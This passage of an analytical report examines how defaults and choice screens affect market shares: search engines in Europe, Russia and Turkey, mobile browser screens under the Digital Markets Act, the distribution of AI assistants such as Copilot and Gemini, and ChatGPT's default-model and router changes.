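| Turkey | Google could no longer require phone makers to set it as the default | Phone makers | over 10 points |

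These figures are from the version published in 2025. In a 2023 draft, the researchers estimated falls of under 2 points in the EEA, 7 in Russia and 12 in Turkey. The pattern is the same in both versions, but the Russian estimate changed, which is a reason not to treat any of the numbers as exact.

The online appendix to the paper sets out a simple model that helps to explain the differences. Some users always choose Google. Each of the others considers Google and one alternative, whichever they know best. The share of all users who end up with search engine j is

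qⱼ = N × Pⱼ × [½ + (vⱼ − v_g + e(mⱼ − m_g)) / 2r]

N is the proportion of people willing to consider an alternative, which rises as more of them see a choice screen. Pⱼ is the chance that j is the alternative they think of. The term in brackets is the chance that they then prefer it to Google. It depends on the differences between the two in quality (vⱼ − v_g) and existing market share (mⱼ − m_g), where e is the value people place on using something popular and r measures how strongly personal taste divides them. The model multiplies these three parts, so a screen that everyone sees will achieve little if people have never heard of the other options or think they are much worse.

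#### Why Russia was different

Russia's choice screen had three advantages: it reached everyone with an Android phone, not just people buying a new one; Yandex, a Russian company, was already familiar; and Yandex offered a good service in Russian. The U.S. Department of Justice cites an internal Google document in which Google's share of Russian Android searches fell by about 19 per cent between 2017 and 2019, enough for Yandex to overtake it. Google's share held steady on Russian iPhones and desktop computers, which had no choice screen, so a nationwide rise in Yandex's popularity is unlikely to explain the change.

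Google faced much weaker competition in most of Europe. In Whinston's slides, it had more than 97 per cent of mobile searches in every European country listed except the Czech Republic, where the local search engine Seznam is well known and Google had 87.7 per cent. Most people who saw the European choice screen had probably never used another search engine. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only about one in eighty Google users picked Bing when asked, which suggests that few such people would switch.

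The design of the European screen didn't help. From March 2020, search engines had to bid at auction for a place on it, so the strongest alternative in a country might not appear at all. Google dropped the auction in September 2021 and listed the five most popular search engines at the top for free. In their appendix, Decarolis and colleagues find no significant fall in Google's share after this change, but their data end only a few months later, and the new screen still reached only people setting up new devices.

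In the 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues also estimated what a better European policy would have achieved. Showing the screen on every Android device would have cut Google's share by about 3 percentage points, and so would guaranteeing a place for its largest competitor in each country. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the small effect of the 2021 redesign. The first is more plausible, but even that change would have left Google with well over 90 per cent of mobile searches in most of Europe.

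#### Turkey changed who picked the default

In 2018 Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to remove contract terms that made phone makers set its search engine as the default and put its search bar on the home screen. The order also barred Google from paying them to keep the old arrangement. Turkish users never got a choice screen, but in May 2020 Yandex announced that it had become the default in the browser and home-screen search bar of Huawei phones that used Huawei's own software services.

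The Turkish result therefore partly reflects the replacement of one default with another. Some people may have used Yandex because they liked it, but others may not have noticed that Huawei had picked it for them. American trade restrictions had also stopped Huawei from putting Google's apps on its newer phones, so the competition authority's action may not have been the only reason for the deal. Google kept more of its position in Europe, where phone makers were also free to drop Google Search but could still earn money from Google for promoting it. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that those payments kept most phone makers from changing anything.

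### Choice screens for browsers

Europe's first large browser choice screen was the Microsoft "ballot". To settle an antitrust case with the European Commission, Microsoft agreed to show a list of competing browsers to European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default. The screen ran from 2010 to 2014. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show it to about 15 million people for more than a year. Internet Explorer lost a lot of market share in Europe while the screen ran, but it also did in the rest of the world, so the European decline is poor evidence of the ballot's effect.

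There is much better evidence on the screens that the EU's Digital Markets Act has required on phones since 7 March 2024. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, used Mozilla's records of how many copies of Firefox people opened each day from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. They compared the 27 EU countries with 43 others and estimated

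log(DAU) = α + β × ChoiceScreen + country effect + week effect + error

DAU is the average number of daily active copies of Firefox in a given country and week. ChoiceScreen equals 1 for EU countries after the screens arrived and 0 otherwise. The country effects account for Firefox being more popular in some countries than others, and the week effects account for anything that changed its use everywhere at once. β is the extra change in the EU after accounting for both. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change is 100 × (e^β − 1).

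After March 2024, the screens raised Firefox use by an average of about 60 per cent on iOS, Apple's phone software, and by 6 per cent on Android. The effect grew over time, so the researchers also estimated it month by month. The table shows some of their monthly results, converted into percentages.

| Months after the rule began | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | +12% | 0% |
| Month 2 | +43% | 0% |
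| Month 10 | +59% | +5% |
| Month 13 | +98% | +3% |
| Month 15 onwards | +113% | +12% |

For most of the first year, the Android estimates were too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Akesson and colleagues prefer the final figures as a measure of the longer-run effect. Across both systems combined, Firefox use was about 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

#### Why the effect was larger on iPhones

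Under the same law, Apple showed its choice screen to existing iPhone owners the first time they opened Safari after installing iOS 17.4. Google showed its choice screen mainly to people setting up a new or reset Android device, and only if Chrome was the default browser. Many iPhone owners therefore saw a screen within weeks, while most Android owners wouldn't see one until they next bought a phone.

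Apple's first browser choice screen had a "Not Now" button, which left Safari as the default. With iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, Apple showed a new screen to people who still had Safari as their default, and they had to scroll through the whole list and choose. If they picked and downloaded a different browser, it also took Safari's place in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. On Android, Chrome usually kept its place in that row even when the user had chosen another browser.

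The timing fits these changes. Firefox's gain on iOS levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent for most of 2024, then roughly doubled in the months after the new screen appeared. But Apple changed several things at once, so it isn't clear whether the forced choice, the second showing or the better position on the home screen mattered most. Android and iOS users may also have differed, since Android had many more Firefox users to begin with, and some of the people most likely to want Firefox may already have had it.

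Akesson and colleagues made a rough estimate of what the Android screen did to the people who saw it. In a survey of smartphone users in five European countries, 36 per cent planned to buy their next phone within a year. If only that share of Android users saw the screen, an overall rise of 12 per cent implies a rise among them of

12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33 per cent

Samsung phones make up about 51 per cent of Android use in the EU, and some of them don't have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung owner saw the screen, the figure becomes

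12 ÷ (0.36 × 0.49) ≈ 68 per cent

The truth should lie between the two if the 36 per cent is right. But that figure is probably too low, because the 12 per cent comes from a period that began more than a year after the rule took effect, by which time more people would have bought a new phone. A higher figure would make the effect on each person smaller. The calculation still supports the researchers' main point that Android's screen had a small overall effect partly because so few people saw it.

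#### Mozilla's part in the study

Mozilla gains from rules that help Firefox compete with Safari and Chrome. It supplied the data, employs two of the seven authors, and had paid for an earlier project by four of the others. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the sharp difference between iOS and Android matches how Apple and Google introduced their choice screens. But Mozilla chose to share data on a product that had gained, and researchers can't check whether smaller browsers that kept their figures private also gained.

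The data also can't show how much people used Firefox, because someone who opened it once in a day counts the same as someone who used it for hours. On an iPhone, a person who picked Firefox from the list would open it whenever they tapped a link in an email, even if they kept using Safari for everything else.

### How Firefox could double without hurting the leader much

The rise of 113 per cent and the fall of less than 1 point in Google's search share look very different partly because one concerns browsers and the other search engines. Google is the default search engine in Firefox, so someone who moves from Safari to Firefox will usually go on searching with Google. Even a huge shift between browsers might therefore not change search shares at all.

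The other reason is that the Firefox figure is a percentage of a small number. Over the four years, Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily active copies on iOS across the EU, and about 3.9 million on Android. Assuming its use would otherwise have been flat, the iOS average implies roughly 700,000 daily active copies without the screens. An increase of 113 per cent would add a little under 800,000, in a union of about 450 million people. The much smaller percentage increase on Android would add nearly half a million.

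To convert growth into market share, multiply it by the share the product started with:

change in percentage points = starting share × growth rate

Suppose Firefox began with 1 per cent of iPhone browsing and Safari with 90 per cent. Growth of 113 per cent would take Firefox to about 2.1 per cent. If every new user came from Safari, Safari would still have about 88.9 per cent.

Safari's loss could be larger than in this example, because the iPhone screen lists up to eleven other browsers. If those browsers started with a combined 10 per cent and each doubled its share, Safari would fall from 90 per cent to 80. The loss could also be smaller, if some of Firefox's new users came from other small browsers rather than from Safari. Akesson and colleagues had data only for Firefox, so they couldn't tell which happened.

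## AI assistants that come installed on a device or inside an app

Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon have built their own AI assistants into products that people already own or use every day. OpenAI had no such product when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people had to seek it out. ChatGPT is still the most widely used assistant in the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 per cent of adults ever use it, compared with 24 per cent for Google's Gemini, 17 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot and 14 per cent for Meta AI.

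Distribution through devices and apps therefore hasn't determined which assistant is most used, though it may be why many people use the others. It is hard to say how many, because the evidence consists of sales figures, surveys and estimates of app use, and no experiment reported here randomly assigned people different pre-installed assistants.

### How many people Copilot reaches and how many use it

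Few assistants have been distributed as widely as Copilot. Microsoft includes it in Windows, the Edge browser and its office programs, and Digital Trends notes that new laptops have a Copilot key.

The most quoted figure about Copilot comes from Microsoft (2026), which told investors in January that it had sold 15 million seats, or individual licences, for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had more than 450 million business seats for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, so about 3.3 per cent of them had the paid Copilot. This version is an add-on with a list price of $30 per person per month, and an employer has to decide to buy it. The low percentage therefore shows that few employers had bought Copilot for most of their staff, not that staff had ignored an assistant already on their computers. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*,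 points out that the 15 million also leaves out consumer subscriptions and office workers who use the free Copilot Chat.

Sales have since grown quickly. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats by July. Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts the previous quarter's total at 20 million and says that many customers now get discounts of 20 to 40 per cent. Even so, only about 7 per cent of business seats had the add-on. The total number of business seats had reached 470 million by October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). Microsoft gave no new figure for Copilot users that month, saying only that daily users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

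Some of the growth comes from very large employers. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. They will have Copilot because their employer picked it, much as many office workers in 1999 used Internet Explorer because company policy required it.

It is unclear how many people with a paid Copilot seat use it. Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, put weekly use at 20 to 30 per cent of paid seats in an internal memo, according to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*. Digital Trends gives the same range but attributes it to surveys of businesses. With 20 million seats, that would be 4 to 6 million people a week. Later in July, Microsoft told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams", its email and meeting programs. Both statements could be true if Microsoft's average left out people who have a seat but don't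 use it. Microsoft also said that customers now take days, not months, to get more than 80 per cent of their users active each month, but didn't say how many customers reach that level.

Microsoft's AI as a whole shows a similar gap between reach and use. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) counted 900 million monthly users of AI features across its products, but only 150 million across all its Copilots. About five in six users of its AI features therefore did not use a Copilot that month.

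Far fewer people use Copilot every day. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites estimates by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, that Copilot had about 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT. Gemini therefore had nearly 14 times as many daily users as Copilot, though in Pew's survey from the same month, only 1.4 times as many Americans had ever used it. These sources cover different populations, and Sensor Tower may miss people who use Copilot inside Word or Windows. But a difference this large suggests that many people who have tried Copilot seldom go back to it.

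Some people have never heard of Copilot, despite its distribution. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* (2026) puts awareness at 57 per cent. Of the people who knew about it, 36 per cent used it in a given month, compared with about 57 per cent for ChatGPT and Gemini. Better publicity might bring in more users, but lack of awareness doesn't explain why people who know about Copilot are less likely to use it.

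### When workers can choose between assistants

The best-known evidence that people prefer other assistants to Copilot comes from Recon Analytics, which surveys American adults every week. The Wall Street Journal reported its findings in early 2026. According to *Recon*, Techmeme's summary of that story, the share of paying AI users whose first choice was Copilot fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026, while Gemini's share rose from 12.8 to 15.7 per cent.

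These are shares of everyone who pays for an AI tool, so Copilot's share could have fallen without Copilot losing any users if other assistants were adding subscribers faster. The total number of paying users would have had to grow by about 63 per cent in six months for the number who turn to Copilot first to stay the same. The share could also fall while Microsoft's sales rose, because someone can have a Copilot seat at work and still turn to ChatGPT first.

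Copilot's 11.5 per cent share of paying users is an upper limit on what distribution can have added to that share, as with Edge's share of browsing. In Pew's survey, the limit is 17 points for the share of adults who ever use Copilot. Both limits are well below the 39 points that Allcott and colleagues simulated for making Bing the default search engine in every desktop browser. The limit could be higher among Windows users alone, since many other people don't have Copilot on their computers.

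Recon also compared workers who had different assistants available. According to Moneywise, 68 per cent used Copilot when it was the only assistant they had, 18 per cent when they also had ChatGPT, and 8 per cent when they had both ChatGPT and Gemini as well. The last figure applies only to workers who had all three assistants, so it doesn't support Moneywise's conclusion that nine in ten of the 450 million people Microsoft can reach choose a competitor.

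The drop from 68 to 18 per cent is large, but Recon compared different workplaces and didn't assign the tools at random. Some employers may have added ChatGPT because their staff disliked Copilot or were already using ChatGPT. If so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of adding it. The result also concerns employers supplying a second assistant, which is different from changing the default. Much of Copilot's use seems to depend on whether people have a competitor readily available, as was the case with AOL's subscribers and Netscape in the 1990s.

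The assistants people are given at work may also affect what they use at home. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* found that exposure at work raised an assistant's use at home by 10 percentage points for Copilot, 9 for Gemini, 4 for ChatGPT and 1 for Meta AI. The difference between Copilot and ChatGPT fits the pattern in search, where being the default increases use more for the less popular product.

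PYMNTS attributes Copilot's result to distribution rather than preference. Among people who had Copilot at work, 79 per cent of baby boomers and older people also used it at home, compared with under half of Mac users. But people who work with Microsoft's software are also more likely to own a Windows PC and to have documents that Copilot handles well, so some may use it at home because it suits them.

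### Gemini, Meta AI and Siri

In later surveys, from June to September 2026, Recon Analytics asked AI users whether they had changed their main assistant in the previous three months. The table covers the 5,751 people who named both the assistant they left and the one they moved to. Alexa+ is Amazon's assistant, best known from its smart speakers.

| Assistant | People who moved to it | People who left it | Gained for each one lost |
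|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 633 | 376 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 2,325 | 1,871 | 1.2 |
| Gemini | 1,400 | 1,251 | 1.1 |
| Copilot | 388 | 496 | 0.8 |
| Alexa+ | 253 | 463 | 0.5 |
| Meta AI | 150 | 316 | 0.5 |

Recon concludes that building an assistant into another product keeps it in use but has rarely made it people's first choice. The figures support this for people who already had a main assistant, but they leave out people choosing one for the first time. A pre-installed product would probably gain most from that second group, as Internet Explorer did in 1997. An assistant that won many users through its placement would also have many who didn't feel strongly about it, and it would tend to lose them once they compared it with others. Net losses among people who switched are therefore evidence that the effect of placement fades, but not that it was small to begin with.

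Gemini is the main exception. People who choose AI tools for their company account for most of ChatGPT's net gain. Among everyone else, Gemini gained 1.3 users for each one it lost, compared with about 1.1 for ChatGPT. Gemini comes with Android phones and appears in Google's other products, but that doesn't prove placement was the reason. About 9 per cent of the people who had moved to Gemini wrote in a reason, and only about a quarter of those mentioned Google search, Chrome, Android or their phone. One said that it "just starts when I type on Google search". When ranking a list of reasons, Gemini's new users chose better answers as their top reason about as often as ChatGPT's did.

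Other data also suggest that many people use Gemini because it is convenient. Among people who hadn't recently switched, 13 per cent of those who mainly used Gemini paid for it, compared with 29 per cent for ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI platforms in late 2025. Nearly half had used Gemini in the previous six months, but those who rated it gave it an average of 3.51 out of 5, below ChatGPT's 3.78. Google has released better models since then, which could explain some of Gemini's growth. Part of Gemini's advantage on Android phones also comes from the restrictions on rival assistants, not from being preset.

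Copilot and Gemini both had enormous distribution, but only Gemini turned much of it into daily use. Similarly, Internet Explorer gained little from coming with Windows until Microsoft had closed most of the quality gap with Netscape.

Meta AI is harder to judge. Its 14 per cent in Pew's survey is far below the share of Americans who use Facebook or Instagram, so most people who could use it apparently don't. But American surveys are a poor guide to its use on WhatsApp, which is much more popular in other countries, and Recon's questionnaire lists the assistant as "Meta/Facebook/Instagram" without mentioning WhatsApp. Surveys may also miss people who use Meta AI without knowing its name, because it appears in search boxes they already used. Counting everyone who has ever received an answer from it would overstate its use, since that would include people who tapped on it once by accident.

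Recon found small net losses for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and for Samsung's Galaxy AI, each equal to about 1 per cent of switchers. It left them out of its main comparison because they do less than a general-purpose assistant. The survey ended in September 2026, so it is little help in judging the new Siri AI in iOS 27. People can also reach ChatGPT through Siri, which blurs the distinction between a pre-installed assistant and one that people seek out. A survey that asks for one main assistant might count these people as users of either. If many people use Siri this way, Apple's distribution helps OpenAI as well as Apple.

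### Why assistants may differ from browsers

ChatGPT had a head start, as Netscape did before Internet Explorer overtook it with the help of people new to the web. AI assistants have fewer newcomers left to attract, but still a great many. In Recon's survey, 55 per cent of respondents used AI at least a few times a month, so nearly half hadn't yet formed a regular habit with any assistant.

Pew's results by age suggest that assistants built into other products may do better among these people. The table shows the share of American adults who ever use each assistant.

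| Age | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 30% | 17% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 34% | 22% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

ChatGPT has 3.6 times as many users as Copilot among adults under 30, but 1.9 times as many among those aged 65 and over. Its lead over Meta AI narrows even more between these age groups, while its lead over Gemini changes little. Older people have been slower to take up AI, and they may be more willing to use an assistant that is already on their device or in their apps. They may also spend more of their time on Facebook or in Microsoft's office programs.

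#### Using several assistants

Assistants have no close equivalent to the default browser, which opens every time someone taps a link. A device maker can control what a button or voice command opens, but someone with a question can just as easily open another app, and many people do. In Recon's survey, 52 per cent of AI users regularly used a second assistant and 29 per cent a third. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4 per cent of respondents had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9 per cent at least three. Recon's lower figures are a better guide to the general public, because the other sample came mostly from technology forums and professional networks, and about 80 per cent of its members used AI daily.

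Because people can use more than one assistant, a pre-installed one can gain millions of users without taking any from ChatGPT. Studies of defaults should therefore measure how many people make an assistant their main one, as well as how many use it at all. Making Copilot the default might raise the share of people who ever use it by 10 points but leave the share who use it as their main assistant unchanged. The second figure matters more commercially, because 87 per cent of people who pay for any AI tool pay for their main one.

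#### How easily people switch

Recon found that 18 per cent of AI users had changed their main assistant in the previous three months, or about 6 per cent a month. That is six or seven times the rate at which customers leave the big American mobile phone companies. The comparison overstates how much people move, because about 90 per cent of switchers who answered a further question still used their old assistant as a second or third choice. Each month, 9 per cent of people who used AI several times a day switched, compared with 3 per cent of those who used it a few times a month. Frequent use may expose the assistants' faults, though heavy users may also be more interested in trying new tools.

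People who switched assistants most often said they wanted better answers, and almost as many said they wanted to try something new. These stated reasons may not be fully reliable, because 13.1 per cent of the people who left ChatGPT before it showed its first advertisement in February 2026 listed "my old tool added ads" among their top three reasons. Afterwards the figure was 12.5 per cent. Switching to a competitor's assistant usually takes only a few minutes, so the effort of setting it up can't keep many people from switching.

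People will probably be less willing to switch assistants if theirs remembers their projects and preferences, because they would have to explain everything again to a new one. The longer they had used the old one, the more they would have to explain. When Awan and colleagues asked people what their favourite assistant lacked, long-term memory was the second most common answer, in 19 of 159 responses. At first, memory would mostly help ChatGPT, which has the most regular users.

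Microsoft and Google have a related advantage because they already hold many people's emails and documents. An office worker may use Copilot because it can search years of company email, which ChatGPT can do only if the employer connects it. That access is a reason to prefer Copilot, even though it comes from Microsoft's position in office software. Neither survey measured how many people stay with an assistant because of memory or stored data.

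### The first assistant people used

Awan and colleagues also asked whether each assistant was the first one a person had used. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, the 100 who had started with it gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while the other 39 gave it 2.82. The researchers say this gap is consistent with habit and with people judging later assistants against their first. If that is why the ratings differ, a company that supplies someone's first assistant could gain a lasting advantage.

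But the gap may come largely from who was left to answer. People rated only assistants they had used in the previous six months, so anyone who had started with ChatGPT, disliked it and given up was missing. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people start with ChatGPT and 100 start with a competitor. In each group, half would rate ChatGPT 5 and half would rate it 3. Of the 50 ChatGPT starters who would give it a 3, 40 stop using it before the survey. The remaining 60 give it an average of

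(50 × 5 + 10 × 3) ÷ 60 ≈ 4.67

If everyone who started with the competitor has recently tried ChatGPT, their average is 4.0. The gap is two thirds of a point, even though starting with ChatGPT changed nobody's opinion of it.

The 39 people who started elsewhere probably also include some who prefer another assistant and use ChatGPT only occasionally, and who would rate it lower whatever they had used first. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time can't establish the cause, and they call this part of their analysis exploratory.

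The first assistant someone uses isn't necessarily pre-installed. ChatGPT was the first for 72 per cent of the users who rated it, most of whom must have sought it out, while Gemini was the first for only 20 per cent of its users. But people who have yet to try an assistant may start with Gemini on a new Android phone or Siri AI on an iPhone. If first impressions last, distribution could matter more for them than it did for the technology enthusiasts who adopted ChatGPT early.

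## The model that answers by default inside an AI product

OpenAI has changed the model that answers by default in ChatGPT many times since August 2025, often for hundreds of millions of people at once. These changes resemble natural experiments because they altered which model people get if they don't choose one. But OpenAI has released few usage figures, and it often changed other things at the same time.

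A standard chat model starts replying almost at once, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in steps, which can take minutes. Reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run but usually give better answers to hard questions. The table, based on OpenAI's release notes, shows which kind people got by default. The cheap Go plan has had the same default as the free plan since December 2025.

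| From | Free plan | Plus plan ($20 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | GPT-4o, then a smaller model after a usage limit | GPT-4o, with reasoning models in a menu |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with a router choosing when to reason | The same, with GPT-5 Thinking also in a menu |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, with reasoning only on request | Router stays |
| 17 March 2026 | Reasoning still only on request | Routing becomes an option inside the menu's settings |
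| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for how much it reasons |
| 14 September 2026 | No change | OpenAI retires automatic switching to reasoning |

For free users, much of this was closer to a locked setting than a default, because they could ask for more reasoning but couldn't go back to an older model. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the standard model for everyone and let only paying users keep its predecessor, for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*.

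### Reasoning models before and after the router

Before GPT-5, Plus subscribers started with GPT-4o and could open a menu to pick a reasoning model such as o3. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that menu a "very confusing mess". GPT-5's router was supposed to make the menu unnecessary by deciding which questions needed a reasoning model.

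Three days after the launch, Altman posted the figures that people now cite as evidence of the router's effect. *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (Çelebi, 2025) reproduces his posts. The share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 per cent on Plus. If we treat the router as the new default and GPT-4o as the old one, the default effect was at least 6 percentage points on the free plan and 17 on Plus.

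Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, took the figures as a sign that very few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o. That is true of any single day, but many more may have done so over a week. If 7 per cent of subscribers used a reasoning model each day, the weekly share could have been anywhere from 7 per cent, if the same people used one every day, to 49 per cent, if each person used one on only one day.

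Since April 2025, free users had been able to try one small reasoning model, o4-mini, by pressing a button, but they didn't have the subscribers' menu. Their figure of under 1 per cent therefore partly reflects limited access, and doesn't show that the rest had considered and rejected a reasoning model.

The figures after the launch are even harder to interpret, because the router's rule largely determined how many people got a reasoning model. OpenAI could have raised the 7 per cent to 30 by routing more questions to a reasoning model, even if what users wanted hadn't changed. To learn how strongly people stick with a default, we would need to know how many of those who got a routed answer tried to avoid it.

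A user also counts towards the 7 per cent after a single routed answer. Suppose everyone asks seven questions a day and the router sends one question in a hundred to a reasoning model, at random. The share of people who get at least one such answer is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8 per cent

A rise to 7 per cent of users could therefore mean that only about 1 per cent of questions went to a reasoning model.

Other things changed in the same few days. The launch drew enormous publicity, and many people were presumably trying GPT-5 out of curiosity. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also lists a malfunctioning router, usage limits and the sudden removal of older models among the launch's problems. Altman announced higher reasoning limits for Plus subscribers the same day he gave his figures, so they probably explain little of the rise he reported. They would have affected any later count, though.

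Publicity is a bigger problem for the Plus figure because subscribers could select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, and the 24 per cent includes those who did. Free users had less opportunity to do this, so the router probably caused most of their increase. The episode is good evidence that the default affects which model people's questions reach, but much weaker evidence of which model they would have picked.

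### Why OpenAI stopped routing for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice". But it said people could "still" select reasoning, so the change doesn't seem to have added an option, though it did guarantee a quick answer to people who didn't want to wait.

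The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises reporting by *WIRED* that gives other reasons for the rollback. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models could take minutes to respond. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

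Cost was probably a reason too. If 100 million people use the free plan on a given day, a rise from 1 to 7 per cent means 6 million more of them get at least one expensive answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not to check which model they had. That is plausible, since few people had used reasoning models before the router, but it is an inference about OpenAI's motives.

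Of these reasons, only the reported fall in daily users describes how people behaved when they got the router. Free users who disliked the delay couldn't pick the fast model from a menu, so some may have used ChatGPT less. Employees who disliked a 12 per cent pension contribution, by contrast, could change the rate. However, the claim that daily use fell comes from one anonymous source, and a competitor's new model could also have reduced ChatGPT's daily use that autumn.

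The December change could have provided the test that was missing in August. Free users had spent four months getting some answers from reasoning models. If their use of these models had then dropped back below 1 per cent, the router would account for nearly all of the increase. If it had settled at 3 or 4 per cent, that would suggest some people had learned to ask for reasoning, much as some Google users kept Bing after being paid to try it. OpenAI gave no usage figures in its announcement and did not promise to publish any later.

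The Decoder and Gizmodo also describe the change as the loss of a safety feature, because the router had sent conversations showing signs of distress to reasoning models. According to OpenAI's release notes, most of that change happened in October 2025. From then on, if the user had left the router on, it sent these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, because OpenAI judged that the faster model now handled them just as well.

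OpenAI later removed the router for paying users too. In March 2026, it moved the router into the menu's settings, leaving it on for people whose last chat had used it. It then retired the router for Plus and Pro in September. Since then, most people who want ChatGPT to reason for longer have had to ask it to, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

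When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year. Goldman describes users who had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners and were distressed to lose them. Others complained about worse performance or having no control over the router. By 12 August 2025, five days after the launch, OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, but free users couldn't select it.

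OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2.

Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could be a large number of people. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates about 100,000, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Sensor Tower's estimate of 440 million for that February would bring the number to 440,000.

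The figure also understates demand if, as the wording suggests, OpenAI divided by all its users, most of whom were on the free plan and couldn't choose GPT-4o. The share among people who had the option would be

0.1 per cent ÷ (share of users who could select GPT-4o)

If 5 per cent of users had a paid plan, 2 per cent of those able to choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. If 10 per cent had one, the share was 1 per cent. Some free users would presumably have chosen GPT-4o too, but the count can't show how many because they didn't have the option.

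There are other reasons to think the figure understates GPT-4o's appeal. Each daily count missed most of the people who used it once or twice a week and everyone who had left ChatGPT over its removal. OpenAI had also spent months making its newer models warmer in response to the complaints, so some people who had wanted GPT-4o in August may have been satisfied with GPT-5.2 by January. But even if 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so, they would have been a small minority. Most paying users had either come to prefer the newer models or didn't care enough to switch.

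The protests show how strongly some of that minority felt. Protesters sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman, and some tried to rebuild it using OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to its models. They had noticed that the model had changed and were willing to do far more than open a menu to get the old one back. In their model of search engines, Allcott and colleagues assumed that people with strong preferences are no more likely to pay attention than anyone else. That assumption looks wrong for a chatbot's most attached users, who may talk to it for hours.

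Protests are a poor guide to how many people are unhappy with a default. Someone who slightly preferred GPT-4o had little reason to write to Altman about it, and a free user who found GPT-5 a bit cold may have just put up with it. A usage count has the opposite weakness, because someone who would barely notice losing a model counts as much as someone who would grieve over it. OpenAI had to consider both, and the protests evidently influenced it more in August 2025 than they did the following February.

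People were also protesting the removal of GPT-4o, which is a bigger change than a new default. If OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and left the old model in the menu, the most attached users could have switched back within seconds.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also retire o3 and GPT-4.5 because of their "limited usage". Only paying users could reach either model, and only through the settings, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Both models were old by then, and few people might have wanted them anyway. But putting a model in the settings reduces its use, so the low usage was partly a result of OpenAI's own design.

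### People who pick a model by hand

Some of the most detailed figures on manual model selection in 2026 come from Anuma, an app that offers models from many companies. In March it introduced a router, which picks a model when the user hasn't chosen one. Anuma's *The Default Effect* (2026) reports the share of messages that went through the router each month.

| Month in 2026 | Share of messages sent with the menu untouched |
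|---|---|
| March | 11% |
| April | 39% |
| May | 58% |
| June | 76% |
| July (to the 27th) | 87% |

Anuma interprets this as growing trust in the router. It says user growth can't explain the trend, because the share rose among both new and returning users. In July the share was 92 per cent for people in their first month and about 60 per cent for everyone else.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The overall share could be as high as 87 per cent only if new users sent more than four fifths of July's messages. If they had sent half, the share would have been about 76 per cent. The returning group also changed from month to month. By July it included people who had joined in May or June, when the router was already handling most messages, so the group's rise from 9 to 60 per cent doesn't show that the same people had stopped choosing. Some of those who used to choose may have left the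 app.

The change among new users is even harder to explain by trust. In March, 13 per cent of their messages used the router, and in July 92 per cent did, but new users in both months had had little time to learn whether it was any good. Anuma may have attracted a different kind of user or made the menu less noticeable, although it says no single release caused a jump.

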